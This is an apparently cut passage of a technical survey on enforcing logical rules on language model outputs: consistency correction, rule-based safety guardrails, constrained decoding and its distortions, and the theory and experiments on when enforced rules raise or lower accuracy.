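A language model writes free text, so there is no fixed list of labels for a final layer to correct. Developers can still apply rules to the answers it gives to related questions, to labels that other programs assign to its text, or to the text itself as the model writes it. Many people use these models only through an online interface, which may return text without probabilities.

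### Making separate answers agree

A question-answering model called Macaw answered that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but also that a sparrow does not have feet. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, built a system called ConCoRD that corrects such contradictions without retraining the model. It works in three steps:

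1. The base model answers a batch of related questions and gives a probability for each candidate answer.
2. A second model, which judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, estimates the relations between pairs of answers.
3. A solver picks the combination of answers with the highest score.

The score is a product of factors. Each chosen answer contributes p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the first model gave that answer, and each broken relation contributes 1 − c, where c is the second model's confidence in that relation. Suppose a model that accepts images gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for "Is this a shark?" and 0.4 for "Is this a fish?", and the second model has 90% confidence that the first "yes" implies the second.

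| Answers | Factor from the base model | Factor from the relation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| shark and fish | 2.33 × 0.67 | 1 | 1.56 |
| shark but not fish | 2.33 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| fish but not shark | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The solver treats the problem as weighted maximum satisfiability, finding the yes-or-no values for which the broken statements have the lowest total weight. When expressed in logarithms, each relation is a soft rule with weight −ln(1 − c), so a model supplies the rules and weights that an expert would otherwise write. In this example, the weight is about 2.3 and the solver returns "shark and fish".

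ConCoRD weights the two models using a setting β between 0 and 1. It raises the base model's factors to the power β and the relation factors to the power 1 − β. With β = 0.9, "shark but not fish" again scores higher, 1.70 to 1.49. Mitchell and colleagues tuned β on separate questions for each task and found that it affected the results more than the other main setting did, which is the confidence below which ConCoRD ignores a relation.

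The method also works for questions with more than two possible answers. In one example, a model's most probable answer is "Tbilisi" for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The second model detects that the two answers conflict, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to "Kabul", the first model's next most probable answer.

The main test used 12,636 facts about 85 entities, such as whether a lion can drink liquids. An earlier system, BeliefBank, also used a solver on these questions, but with rules that people collected in advance. The table compares the two sources of rules. The last column shows the share of applicable collected rules that the answers obeyed.

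| Model | Source of rules | F1 score | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | none | 0.831 | 83.5% |
| Macaw-Large | estimated by the second model | 0.914 | 92.0% |
| Macaw-Large | collected by people | 0.862 | 93.4% |
| Macaw-3B | none | 0.855 | 87.1% |
| Macaw-3B | estimated by the second model | 0.931 | 94.7% |
| Macaw-3B | collected by people | 0.905 | 93.6% |

Answers were more accurate with the estimated relations than with the collected rules. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting relations and discarding doubtful ones may work better than strictly following rules written in advance.

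On questions about photographs, ConCoRD raised the accuracy of one model from 65.6% to 70.6% and of another from 78.4% to 80.4%. It chose between each model's two most probable answers, so the highest possible accuracies were 82.4% and 88.2%. A user can also add a true sentence as a fixed fact. Doing this for general-knowledge questions raised the F1 score of the largest model tested from 0.332 to 0.351.

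ConCoRD adds computation because 100 answers form 9,900 ordered pairs to compare. The best relation model differed between tasks, with no obvious way to predict which would work. Because the solver gives more weight to confident answers, it can change a correct answer to match a confident mistake.

### Combining scores for harmful content

A guardrail is a separate model that checks the text going into or out of a language model and flags harmful content. Many guardrails score several categories, such as self-harm and violence, without using the logical links between them. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) added those links as rules. Some rules connect a category to the final decision, such as "self-harm implies unsafe". Others connect categories to each other, such as "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm".

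R²-Guard takes a probability for each category and for "unsafe" from existing classifiers. It then gives every combination μ of yes-or-no values a score:

F(μ) = (product of the label probabilities) × exp( Σ w over the rules that μ obeys )

The probability that the text is unsafe is the total score of the combinations that include "unsafe", divided by the total score of all combinations. This model is a Markov logic network, which Richardson and Domingos developed, with the classifiers' probabilities as input.

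Suppose the classifiers give self-harm a probability of 0.7 and unsafe 0.4, the same numbers as for shark and fish. With a weight of 2, the rule "self-harm implies unsafe" multiplies the score of each permitted combination by e² ≈ 7.4. The probability of "unsafe" becomes:

(0.28 + 0.12) × 7.4 / (0.58 × 7.4 + 0.42) ≈ 0.63

The text's "unsafe" probability now exceeds a threshold of 0.5. If the classifiers had given self-harm 0.05 and unsafe 0.1, the same rule would have raised "unsafe" only to 0.104. In an example from Kang and Li, the full set of rules raises the probability for an unsafe prompt from 0.48 to 0.63.

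The weights can come from labelled texts or from simulated scores. To simulate scores, the method draws a random score for each category, discards sets of scores that contradict a rule between categories, and labels each remaining set unsafe if any score in it exceeds 0.5. The weights from simulated scores performed about as well as those from labelled texts.

Twenty categories plus "unsafe" have about two million combinations. A faster version splits the categories into groups with few links between them and processes one group at a time. Four groups of five, each with "unsafe" added, have 256 combinations in total. This version cut the time for the logical step by 94% with almost no change in the results.

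Kang and Li tested R²-Guard on six datasets. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a guardrail that ranks every unsafe text above every safe one.

| Guardrail | Average score | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.733 | 0.37 |
| LlamaGuard | 0.772 | 1.34 |
| Highest score from several classifiers | 0.816 | 1.34 |
| R²-Guard, all combinations | 0.869 | 1.45 |
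| R²-Guard, grouped categories | 0.869 | 1.35 |

The third row is the most informative comparison because it uses the same classifiers as R²-Guard but without the rules. The logical step therefore added about 0.05.

R²-Guard also resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get past safety checks. On average, it flagged 98.7% of harmful prompts under attack, compared with 74.7% for the classifiers without rules. But this test contained only harmful prompts, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A rule of the form "category implies unsafe" can only raise the probability of "unsafe", which helps in such a test but can cause false alarms on harmless prompts.

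A developer can add a category by adding a classifier and editing the rules, but someone has to write those rules. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) instead trained a guardrail to write out its reasoning, using 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps in total. The largest version scored about 21 points higher than LlamaGuard 3 on average F1 across 13 test sets. The guardrail's reasoning does not have to follow any fixed set of rules, so users can't change a decision by editing a rule.

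### Forbidding tokens that would break a rule

Rules can also apply to text as the model writes it. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Token masking sets a token's probability to zero if choosing it would make the rule impossible to satisfy, then rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to one. Developers use token masking to make models produce valid code or JSON, a format for passing data between programs.

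Masking guarantees that finished text obeys the rule, but it distorts the probabilities of the permitted texts. Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is "a" with probability 0.9 or "b" with probability 0.1. The rule requires the second token to be "x", which has probability 0.01 after "a" and 0.9 after "b". Masking produces "ax" with probability 0.9, because it allows either first token and then forces "x". Without masking, "ax" makes up only about 9% of the model's outputs that obey the rule.

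Both first tokens can lead to a permitted text, so masking leaves their probabilities unchanged. It then forces "x" in either case.

| Text | Original model | Masking | Original model, conditioned on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| bx | 0.090 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| anything else | 0.901 | 0 | 0 |

Masking returns "ax" 90% of the time, although the model assigns "bx" ten times the probability. This happens because the mask takes effect only after the model has generated a first token that makes "x" unlikely.

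Each step of masking is a projection, like those in posterior regularization. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the KL divergence of each step as ln(1/α), where α is the total probability of the permitted tokens at that step. In this example, the divergence is 0 at the first step, and forcing "x" at the second adds 4.61 after "a" or 0.11 after "b". The average is 0.9 × 4.61 + 0.1 × 0.11 ≈ 4.16. Conditioning the whole text on the rule gives a divergence of only −ln 0.099 ≈ 2.31, so projecting at each step does not produce the closest distribution over whole texts that satisfies the rule.

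The exact correction needs one more quantity. Let h be the probability that the model, continuing freely from the text so far, will end up obeying the rule. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the correct probability of the next token v is:

p(v) × h(text so far, then v) / h(text so far)

For "a", this gives 0.9 × 0.01/0.099 ≈ 0.09, as in the last column of the table. For real text, h is a sum over all possible continuations. There are far too many to list, so practical methods have to estimate h or correct for leaving it out.

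### Estimating what comes next

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) presents Ctrl-G, which estimates h with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model whose sums a computer can calculate exactly. Ctrl-G trains the hidden Markov model once, on unconstrained output from the language model, and can then reuse it for any rule.

The user writes the rule as a finite automaton, a machine that reads tokens and moves between states. For the rule that a text must contain "gets cold", one state means the phrase has not started, another means the last word was "gets", and a third means the phrase is complete. A text obeys the rule if it ends in the third state.

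Let W(t, z, s) be the probability of obeying the rule when, after t tokens, the hidden Markov model is in state z and the automaton is in state s. Ctrl-G works backwards from the last token, where W is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise:

W(t, z, s) = Σ p(z′|z) × p(v|z′) × W(t + 1, z′, s′)

The sum runs over every next hidden state z′ and next token v, and s′ is the automaton's state after it reads v. The time needed is proportional to n × m × h², where n is the number of tokens, m is the number of connections between the automaton's states, and h is the number of hidden states (not the probability above). Zhang and colleagues used 32,768 hidden states, so h² is about a billion.

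Even a rough estimate from the simpler model helps. If it put the chance of "x" at 0.05 after "a" and 0.8 after "b", Ctrl-G would return "ax" 36% of the time, which is above the correct 9% but much closer to it than masking's 90%. The output obeys the rule however poor the estimate is, because Ctrl-G still gives zero probability to any token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy.

When asked to end a sentence with "in the park", a masking program attached the phrase to unrelated words, while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

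In the main experiment, Ctrl-G guided a 7-billion-parameter language model as it added text to stories. The rules required certain phrases, a certain length, or both. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, received the same rules in the form of instructions. People who did not know the rules rated the quality of each text from 1 to 5. The quality column also includes texts written without any rule.

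| Task and system | Obeys the rules | Quality | Obeys the rules with quality above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story, GPT-4 | 57% | 4.40 | 56% |
| Continuing a story, Ctrl-G | 100% | 4.08 | 92% |
| Inserting text, GPT-4 | 36% | 3.44 | 24% |
| Inserting text, Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.67 | 79% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations but often missed the required phrase or length. The small model behind Ctrl-G followed the rules only 23% and 12% of the time when given them as instructions.

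Other methods train a neural network to estimate h. Meng describes one of these, called NADO. When a sentence had to include several given words, a system using NADO included all of them 88.8% of the time, and Ctrl-G always did.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, learn the correction for one grammar at a time. Their method, SHIM, has the language model write 1,000 texts without constraints and records whether each one is valid. It then trains a small classifier to predict validity from the next token and the text's position in the grammar, which a masking program already tracks. Training takes at most five minutes. SHIM then multiplies each permitted token's probability by the classifier's estimate.

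SHIM was tested on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, with a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The table shows the average KL divergence from the model's own distribution conditioned on the grammar. ASAp is an earlier method that draws texts repeatedly and learns to avoid dead ends.

| Method | Average KL divergence | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
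| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |
| SHIM, simple classifier | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |

The simple classifier removed about three-quarters of the divergence and was faster than masking alone, probably because it avoided openings that force a long ending. ASAp did worse than masking partly because Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 texts per grammar, before it had settled. The gains were less consistent on four database queries, and masking came closest to the target on one of them. The divergence figures measure how closely the outputs follow the language model's probabilities, and a close match helps the user only if the model gives good texts high probability.

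### Drawing several texts and weighting them

The simplest unbiased method is rejection sampling, which generates texts without constraints and discards those that break the rule. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the accepted texts follow the correct distribution, but that the number of attempts has no upper limit. In the two-token example, 9.9% of texts satisfy the rule, so each accepted text takes about ten attempts on average. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces the waste by avoiding beginnings that have already failed.

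Weighting makes more use of each attempt. It generates texts with masking, then weights each text by the product of α, the total probability of the permitted tokens, across all steps. Of 100 two-token texts, about 90 would be "ax", with a weight of 0.01 each, and about 10 would be "bx", with a weight of 0.9 each. The weights total 0.9 for "ax" and 9 for "bx", so "ax" gets the correct share, about 9%.

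*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) applies the weights while the texts are still incomplete. Its method extends several partial texts at once, updates their weights, and regularly replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. It can also run checks that are too slow to apply to every possible token, such as executing a partly written program to see whether it fails.

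The tests ran ten texts at a time on models with 8 billion parameters. The tasks were to state a planning goal in a formal language, write database queries, and write formulas for drug-like molecules. The first two columns show accuracy, and the third shows a drug-likeness score between 0 and 1.

| Method | Planning goals | Database queries | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 6.3% | 53.1% | 0.132 |
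| Masking | 8.6% | 55.9% | 0.189 |
| Masking with weights | 8.3% | 59.7% | 0.228 |
| Full method | 41.9% | 62.0% | 0.577 |

Correcting the distortion helped modestly on two tasks and made no significant difference on the third. Loula and colleagues conclude that masking may distort code less than it distorts ordinary language. Most of the improvement came from the extra checks and from replacing weak texts early. For planning goals, the check simulated a plan already known to be correct, which a real user might not have. The checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

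Weighting works poorly if masking rarely produces good texts. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) therefore combines weighting with the lookahead of Ctrl-G, and reports that the combination needs far fewer texts for a good approximation. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) saves time at each step by drawing tokens until one passes the check, instead of checking the whole vocabulary.

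### The cost in time and accuracy

Masking now slows text generation only modestly on some systems. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter models using vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Requiring valid JSON reduced the amount of text produced per second by 5% to 21%, compared with a predicted drop of at least half. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), constrained answers to a set of school mathematics problems took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on the software and the task.

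Masking can also affect accuracy. According to *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that enforcing a format on small models made every output valid but lowered accuracy in those with fewer than 3 billion parameters. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) also found that masking removed format errors but left errors of meaning, to an extent that depended on the model's size.

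One remedy is to have the model write an unconstrained draft before the rule applies. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* adds this draft to the prompt, then enforces the format on a second answer. The draft makes the permitted tokens more probable, so masking changes the model's probabilities less. If a draft raised the probability of "x" after "a" from 0.01 to 0.5, the distortion from forcing "x", measured by its negative log probability, would fall from 4.61 to 0.69. The drawback is that the user pays for the extra text.

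### Training a generator with labelled phrases

A developer who can train the generator can also teach it to choose a hidden label, called a control state, for each phrase before writing it. *Posterior Control of Blackbox Generation* (Li and Rush, 2020) applies this method to programs that turn a table of facts into a sentence, such as a description of a coffee shop from its name, area and customer rating. Each label identifies the field of the table that the phrase describes. The method requires access to training, so "blackbox" here means that nobody interprets the network's internal computation.

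The training texts have no such labels, so Li and Rush used posterior regularization to guide how the model assigns them. If a phrase matches a field word for word, a penalty encourages the model to give it that field's label. Other penalties discourage the model from using that label elsewhere and encourage it to use each field once. After training, a user can fix the order of the labels, for example area before rating, and the generator writes a sentence in that order.

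Li and Rush compared penalties with fixed labels, which treat every word-for-word match as certain, on restaurant descriptions. Penalties scored 72.9 out of 100 for overlap with human-written descriptions, compared with 69.4 for fixed labels and 69.1 for no guidance. The version with penalties also used a label for every field in the table, while the one with fixed labels did so for 83.3% of fields. Fixed labels could force a wrong choice when two fields had the same value. The method's main weakness is that it misses paraphrases, such as "cheap" for a price of less than 10 dollars.

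### When the interface returns only text

Masking, Ctrl-G and SHIM all change token probabilities, so a user who receives only finished text cannot use them unless the provider runs them. That user can still use rejection sampling, checking each text and requesting another if it breaks a rule. This takes few attempts if most texts follow the rule, but an average of 100 if only 1% do.

ConCoRD needs a probability for each answer, which a user can estimate by asking each question many times and counting how often each answer appears. R²-Guard needs only the text, because its own classifiers supply the probabilities.

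Better instructions can also raise compliance, but they don't guarantee it. *When Correct Isn't Usable* tested a method that revises the prompt automatically. With the original prompt, none of GPT-4o's answers to the school mathematics problems were both correct and in the required format. With the revised prompt, 95.2% were, and the answers arrived faster.

*Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (Geng, Döner and colleagues, 2024) restores the guarantee by adding a second model. The black-box model first writes an unconstrained answer, called the sketch. A smaller model on the user's own computer then rewrites the sketch with masking, so the final text obeys the rule.

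The main task was to extract facts from text as triples, such as "Mona Lisa, located in, Louvre Museum". The rule allowed only names from a catalogue of 1.5 million entities and 857 relations. The table gives F1 scores on two datasets, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model as the rewriter.

| Model that writes the sketch | Wiki-NRE, sketch | Wiki-NRE, rewritten | SynthIE, sketch | SynthIE, rewritten |
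|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | 52.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.4 | 37.4 | 23.8 | 45.1 |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion parameters | 25.7 | 32.5 | 29.4 | 43.6 |

The rewriter alone, with the same rule, scored 32.8 and 29.4, so GPT-4's sketches contributed much of the content. Direct access to the model that wrote the sketches would have worked better than rewriting them. When Geng and colleagues applied masking to the large LLaMA-2 model itself, it scored 42.3 and 55.8, well above the rewritten versions of its sketches.

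Masking also distorts the rewriter's choices, which can introduce mistakes. In one example, a sketch contains "Musée du Louvre", but the catalogue lists the museum as "Louvre Museum". A rewriter that keeps only one partial answer writes "Musée", cannot continue with "du Louvre", and ends with "Musée d'Orsay", a different museum. Beam search can avoid this by keeping "Louvre Museum" as an alternative.

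In a second task, GPT-4 had to mark the grammatical structure of sentences with labelled brackets. Rewriting raised the share of valid structures from 86.0% to 92.5%, but the share of outputs that left out words also rose, from 2.3% to 6.0%. The rule covered only the brackets and labels. A more detailed grammar made every structure valid, but Geng and colleagues used the simpler one for the main test because the detailed one is hard to write.

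## When enforcing a rule raises or lowers accuracy

Enforcing a rule can correct a model's mistakes or replace right answers with wrong ones. Rules made citation labelling more accurate in Chang and colleagues' experiments, but in Lee and colleagues' experiments, using search to fully enforce noisy rules lowered the score.

Wang and colleagues work out when enforcing a rule raises or lowers accuracy for classifiers that choose one of several classes, such as the four combinations of shark and fish in the running example. They study constrained inference on a trained model and a penalty for violations during training.

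### Comparing the model's violations with those of the labels

The main theorem concerns cross-entropy risk, which is the average log loss, or −ln of the probability that the model gives to the true label. It depends on two quantities:

- V, the model's violation probability, averaged over inputs
- V_true, the share of inputs whose true label breaks the rule

A constrained conditional model subtracts a penalty μ from the score of every forbidden output. Wang and colleagues prove that some positive μ lowers the cross-entropy risk if and only if the average probability the original model gives to forbidden outputs (V) is greater than the rate at which the correct output is itself forbidden (V_true).

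Suppose a model gives "shark but not fish" a probability of 0.3 for every photograph in a collection, and the annotators forgot to add "fish" to 10% of the photographs. Then V is 0.3 and V_true is 0.1. Raising μ slightly from zero moves probability from the forbidden output to the permitted ones. If a photograph's label obeys the rule, the log of its probability rises at a rate of V = 0.3 per unit of μ. If the label breaks the rule, the log falls at a rate of 1 − V = 0.7. The average rate is:

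0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.2 = V − V_true

As the penalty μ grows, the corrected model breaks the rule less often, so each further increase helps less. The gain peaks when the corrected model breaks the rule as often as the labels do, and further increases reduce it. If the uncorrected model breaks the rule no more often than the labels do, no penalty helps.

Wang and colleagues also give a lower bound on the total gain:

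gain ≥ V(1 − e^(−μ)) − μ × V_true

The bound holds because a penalty of t multiplies the probability of each forbidden output by e^(−t) and then rescales all probabilities upwards. The violation probability is therefore at least V × e^(−t). Integrating this lower bound from t = 0 to t = μ gives the first term, and the second term is the penalty on labels that break the rule.

In the example, the bound is largest at μ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, where it guarantees a gain of about 0.09, and it stays positive until μ reaches about 2.8. Because every photograph has the same violation probability, the exact gain simplifies to −ln(0.7 + 0.3e^(−μ)) − 0.1μ.

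| Penalty μ | Gain if the label obeys the rule | Gain if the label breaks it | Average gain | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.126 | −0.374 | 0.076 | 0.068 |
| 1.10 | 0.223 | −0.875 | 0.113 | 0.090 |
| 1.35 | 0.251 | −1.099 | 0.116 | 0.087 |
| 2.8 | 0.331 | −2.469 | 0.051 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.354 | −4.646 | −0.146 | −0.202 |
| infinite | 0.357 | −infinite | −infinite | −infinite |

The hard rule in the last row gives zero probability to any true label that breaks it, so one such label makes the cross-entropy infinite. If no true label breaks the rule, enforcing it cannot raise the cross-entropy, and the reduction equals the model's average semantic loss.

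The range of penalties for which the bound is positive depends only on the ratio of V to V_true. Its upper limit is about 0.87 when the model breaks the rule 1.5 times as often as the labels do, 2.8 at three times as often, and almost 10 at ten times as often. A good weight therefore depends on the model as well as the rule. Chang and colleagues' formula, which uses only the labels, gives a weight of about 2.2 for a rule that 10% of labels break. That weight would lower the cross-entropy by 0.09 in this example, but raise it by 0.08 for a model with a violation probability of 0.15 on every photograph.

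A developer can estimate V from unlabelled inputs, but estimating V_true requires labelled ones.

### Cross-entropy and accuracy can disagree

Cross-entropy penalises a hard rule severely for any noise, but other measures penalise it less. Wang and colleagues also analyse the expected error, one minus the probability of the true label, which can never exceed 1. Suppose the model in the example gives the true label a probability of 0.5 when that label obeys the rule and 0.2 when it does not. A hard rule raises the first probability to 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.714 and lowers the second to 0. The expected error falls by 0.9 × 0.214 − 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.17, although the cross-entropy becomes infinite. Ruling out the forbidden labels adds little error here because the model was unlikely to predict them anyway.

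Accuracy depends only on the model's top output. Enforcing a hard rule raises accuracy if it corrects more predictions than it makes wrong. When the true labels always obey the rule, any prediction that breaks it is already wrong, so replacing that prediction cannot reduce the number of completely correct outputs. It can still reduce the number of correct individual labels. For example, if a network labels a dolphin "shark" but not "fish", a layer that enforces the rule that sharks are fish can add "fish" as a second wrong label.

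### What a penalty does during training

Adding a penalty to the training objective changes which model the developer ends up with. Wang and colleagues study training that minimises:

expected error + ρ × V

If ρ is the penalty weight and V_min is the lowest violation any candidate model can achieve, the trained model's violation is at most V_min + 1/ρ. For example, if ρ = 10 and V_min = 0, the violation is at most 0.1.

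Ruling out models that break the rule helps when labels are scarce, because a smaller set of candidates is less likely to contain one that fits the labelled examples by luck and then fails on new ones. Unlabelled inputs can be used to rule out many of these models. The benefit may be small, though. For a linear classifier with ten classes, a rule that excludes one class lowers Wang and colleagues' bound on model complexity by at most about 3%.

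The drawback is a bias towards models that break the rule less, even if they are less accurate. With unlimited data, the penalty can raise the expected error by as much as ρ × (V₀ − V_min), where V₀ is the violation of the most accurate model. This can happen even if the labels never break the rule. The table shows three candidate models for photographs that all show a shark, with the correct label "shark and fish".

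| Model | Correct label | Other permitted outputs | Forbidden output | Correct label after a hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate alone | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| No violations | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Most violations | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

Training with any penalty ρ above 0.25 selects the model with no violations, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.55. Training without the penalty selects the most accurate model, and enforcing a hard rule at prediction time then raises that model's probability for the correct label from 0.60 to 0.75.

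Of the three models, the one that breaks the rule most often is the least accurate alone but the most accurate once the rule is enforced, because almost all its mistakes are forbidden outputs, which enforcement removes. A developer can find such a model by applying the rule during training as well as at prediction time. Wang and colleagues show that, if the labels never break the rule, training this way minimises the cross-entropy minus the semantic loss. A training penalty adds the semantic loss instead, so the two methods treat violations in opposite ways.

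A model trained with a rule enforced may do worse than a model trained without it once the rule is removed, as one network did in Hu and colleagues' sentiment experiments. Training with the rule can also help only slightly, as it did for Casper on the Warcraft maps.

### Using a penalty and then enforcing the rule

A strong penalty can leave nothing for later constrained inference to improve. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens with a noisy rule when V_true is greater than V_min and:

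ρ ≥ 1/(V_true − V_min)

If 10% of labels break the rule and V_min is 0.02, the threshold weight is 12.5. At that weight, the trained model's violation is at most 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.1, so it breaks the rule no more often than the labels do. Further correction would then not lower the cross-entropy.

A mild penalty can work well with constrained inference if training applies both. Suppose the model with V = 0.3 is the best that ordinary training can produce, and the developer uses a soft rule with μ = 1.35 and a penalty based on the semantic loss instead of V. The theorem then guarantees a lower cross-entropy than ordinary training for any penalty weight below about 1.1.

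### Results on nine tasks

The theory describes averages over unlimited data, so experiments have to show how large these effects are in practice. Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues measured them in GLUECons by adding rules to the same base models in several ways. Two methods use the rules in training:

- Primal-dual training gives each rule a multiplier and measures violations with soft logic.
- Sampling loss estimates the semantic loss from randomly drawn outputs.

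Integer programming instead enforces the rules at prediction time. The table covers the seven tasks with ordinary labelled training data. The first column of figures gives an accuracy or F1 score, and the others show the change in points. The last column gives the better of the two results from combining integer programming with each training method.

| Task | No rules | Primal-dual | Sampling loss | Integer programming | Best combination |
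|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.23 | +0.14 | −1.17 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| CIFAR-100, two levels of labels | 58.03 | not tested | +0.39 | +2.88 | +2.42 |
| Questions about cause and effect | 74.77 | +2.17 | +2.54 | +4.03 | +4.15 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 74.00 | +0.25 | +0.55 | +8.90 | +8.75 |
| Facts about entities | 94.90 | +0.94 | −0.29 | +0.21 | +2.68 |
| Entities and their relations | 90.15 | −1.00 | −0.30 | +3.02 | +2.40 |
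| Tagging names | 89.56 | +0.97 | −0.17 | +0.61 | +1.07 |

Integer programming beat both training methods on five of the seven tasks and never lowered a score. Adding a training method increased the gain on some tasks and reduced it on others. The results do not report variation between runs, which Krishna and colleagues found to be large for a sentiment network, so the many differences of less than one point may be due to chance.

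The training methods sometimes improved compliance with the rules but made predictions worse. On the name-tagging task, sampling loss cut the rate of violations from 2.19% to 0.16%, but the F1 score fell slightly. On the entity and relation task, both training methods reduced violations but lowered the F1 score.

The same penalties became useful with less training data, as the theory predicts. Sampling loss lowered the scores for digits, relations and name tagging when the models trained on all the data. With less data, it raised the score for digits by 3.19 points (using 5% of the data), relations by 3.36 (20%) and name tagging by 2.62 (30%). Integer programming also helped more on these tasks when data was reduced, and its gain on relations rose from 3.02 to 8.86 points.

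The task about facts was an exception. With a quarter of the data, all three methods lowered its F1 score by 0.49 to 3.03 points. Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues suggest that rules about consistency between answers help less with small datasets because these contain fewer related questions. The rules for this task are also sometimes wrong, such as the rule that a bird can fly, which is false for penguins. With all the data, the base model broke the rules in only 0.22% of cases, which may be no more often than the true facts break them.

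Rules can also help a weaker model outperform a stronger one. On the questions about cause and effect, the smaller base model scored 73.80% without rules and 78.31% with rules enforced by integer programming. The larger model scored 74.77% without rules.

On one of the remaining tasks, the rule was the main source of information. The network was trained on pairs of handwritten digits labeled only with their sum, and the rule required the predicted digits to add up to that sum. Without the rule, the network identified 9% of digits correctly, about the same as random guessing. Integer programming lowered this to 6.9%, because the network's probabilities gave it no useful way to choose among pairs with the right sum. Both training methods raised accuracy above 98%, about the same as training with a label for each digit.

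### Rules written by language models

All these results depend on someone writing the rules correctly. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, from October 2026, tested whether language models can do this. Its benchmark has 18 tasks, including ROAD-R, CIFAR-100, sushi rankings and small Warcraft maps. Each task has a plain-language description, a list of variables and a set of rules that people wrote or checked.

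The study scored each generated rule against a reference rule. Recall is the share of outputs permitted by the reference rule that the generated rule also permits, and precision is the share of outputs permitted by the generated rule that the reference rule also permits. The best of 11 open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 0.84 for recall and 0.80 for precision, while 7.8% of its rules had syntax errors. The worst, gemma3-27b, averaged an F1 score of 0.04, and more than half its rules had syntax errors.

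Across all models, describing each rule in detail in the instructions raised the average F1 score from 0.33 to 0.46. Asking for the rules as a program in CPMpy, a Python library for constraints, gave an average of 0.58, compared with 0.36 for a standard format that lists the logical clauses as numbers.

The study then used rules from three of the models to train networks with semantic probabilistic layers. For each task, it compared these networks with the same network trained on the reference rule. The three models wrote usable rules in 41 of 54 attempts, and 37 of these were logically equivalent to the reference.

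| Generated rule | Outputs it permits, relative to the reference | Change in F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent, 37 cases | 1.00 | −0.09 to +0.05 |
| Too permissive, Warcraft, two cases | 1.75 | −0.03 and −0.01 |
| Too strict in places and too permissive in others, ROAD-R | 1.03 | −0.09 |
| Too strict, matching shapes and colours | 0.02 | −0.11 |

Even equivalent rules changed the score by as much as 0.09, so errors in the rule may not fully explain the drop on ROAD-R. The strict rule excluded 98% of the valid outputs and caused the largest drop, 0.11. Equivalent rules from the other two models lowered the score on the same task by 0.04 and 0.05, so the errors may account for only about half of the 0.11.

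According to the theory, a rule that is too strict is a more serious error than one that is too permissive, because some true labels break it and no amount of training can make the layer predict them. A permissive rule still allows every true label, and the network can learn from examples to avoid the extra outputs. On the Warcraft task, every prediction obeyed the reference rule even though the generated rule permitted 75% more outputs. The test maps resembled the training maps, so a permissive rule might do more harm on unfamiliar inputs.

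### Right answers from wrong labels

Incomplete rules cause a different problem when a network learns some of its labels only through the rules, as in the task with sums. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes how a network can swap two digits and still satisfy every rule. Suppose the digits 1 and 2 only appear together in training, with the sum 3. A network that reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 still gets the sum right. One training example with two 1s and the sum 2 would rule out this swap, because the network would read both digits as 2s and get 4.

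Correct and complete rules do not always prevent such errors. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a driving system that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. If its training labels show only whether to stop, a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights decides when to stop just as accurately as one that recognises both. Measuring only the final decision does not reveal the mistake, so a developer also needs some examples with labels for pedestrians and lights.

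## Whether enforced rules make a model more interpretable and controllable

Meng proposed constrained inference as a way to control models that people cannot understand, while Hu and colleagues hoped that rules would also make neural networks easier to interpret. These claims are separate, because a rule can give a user some control over a network's behaviour even if nobody understands how the network reaches its predictions.

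### What a user can change and check

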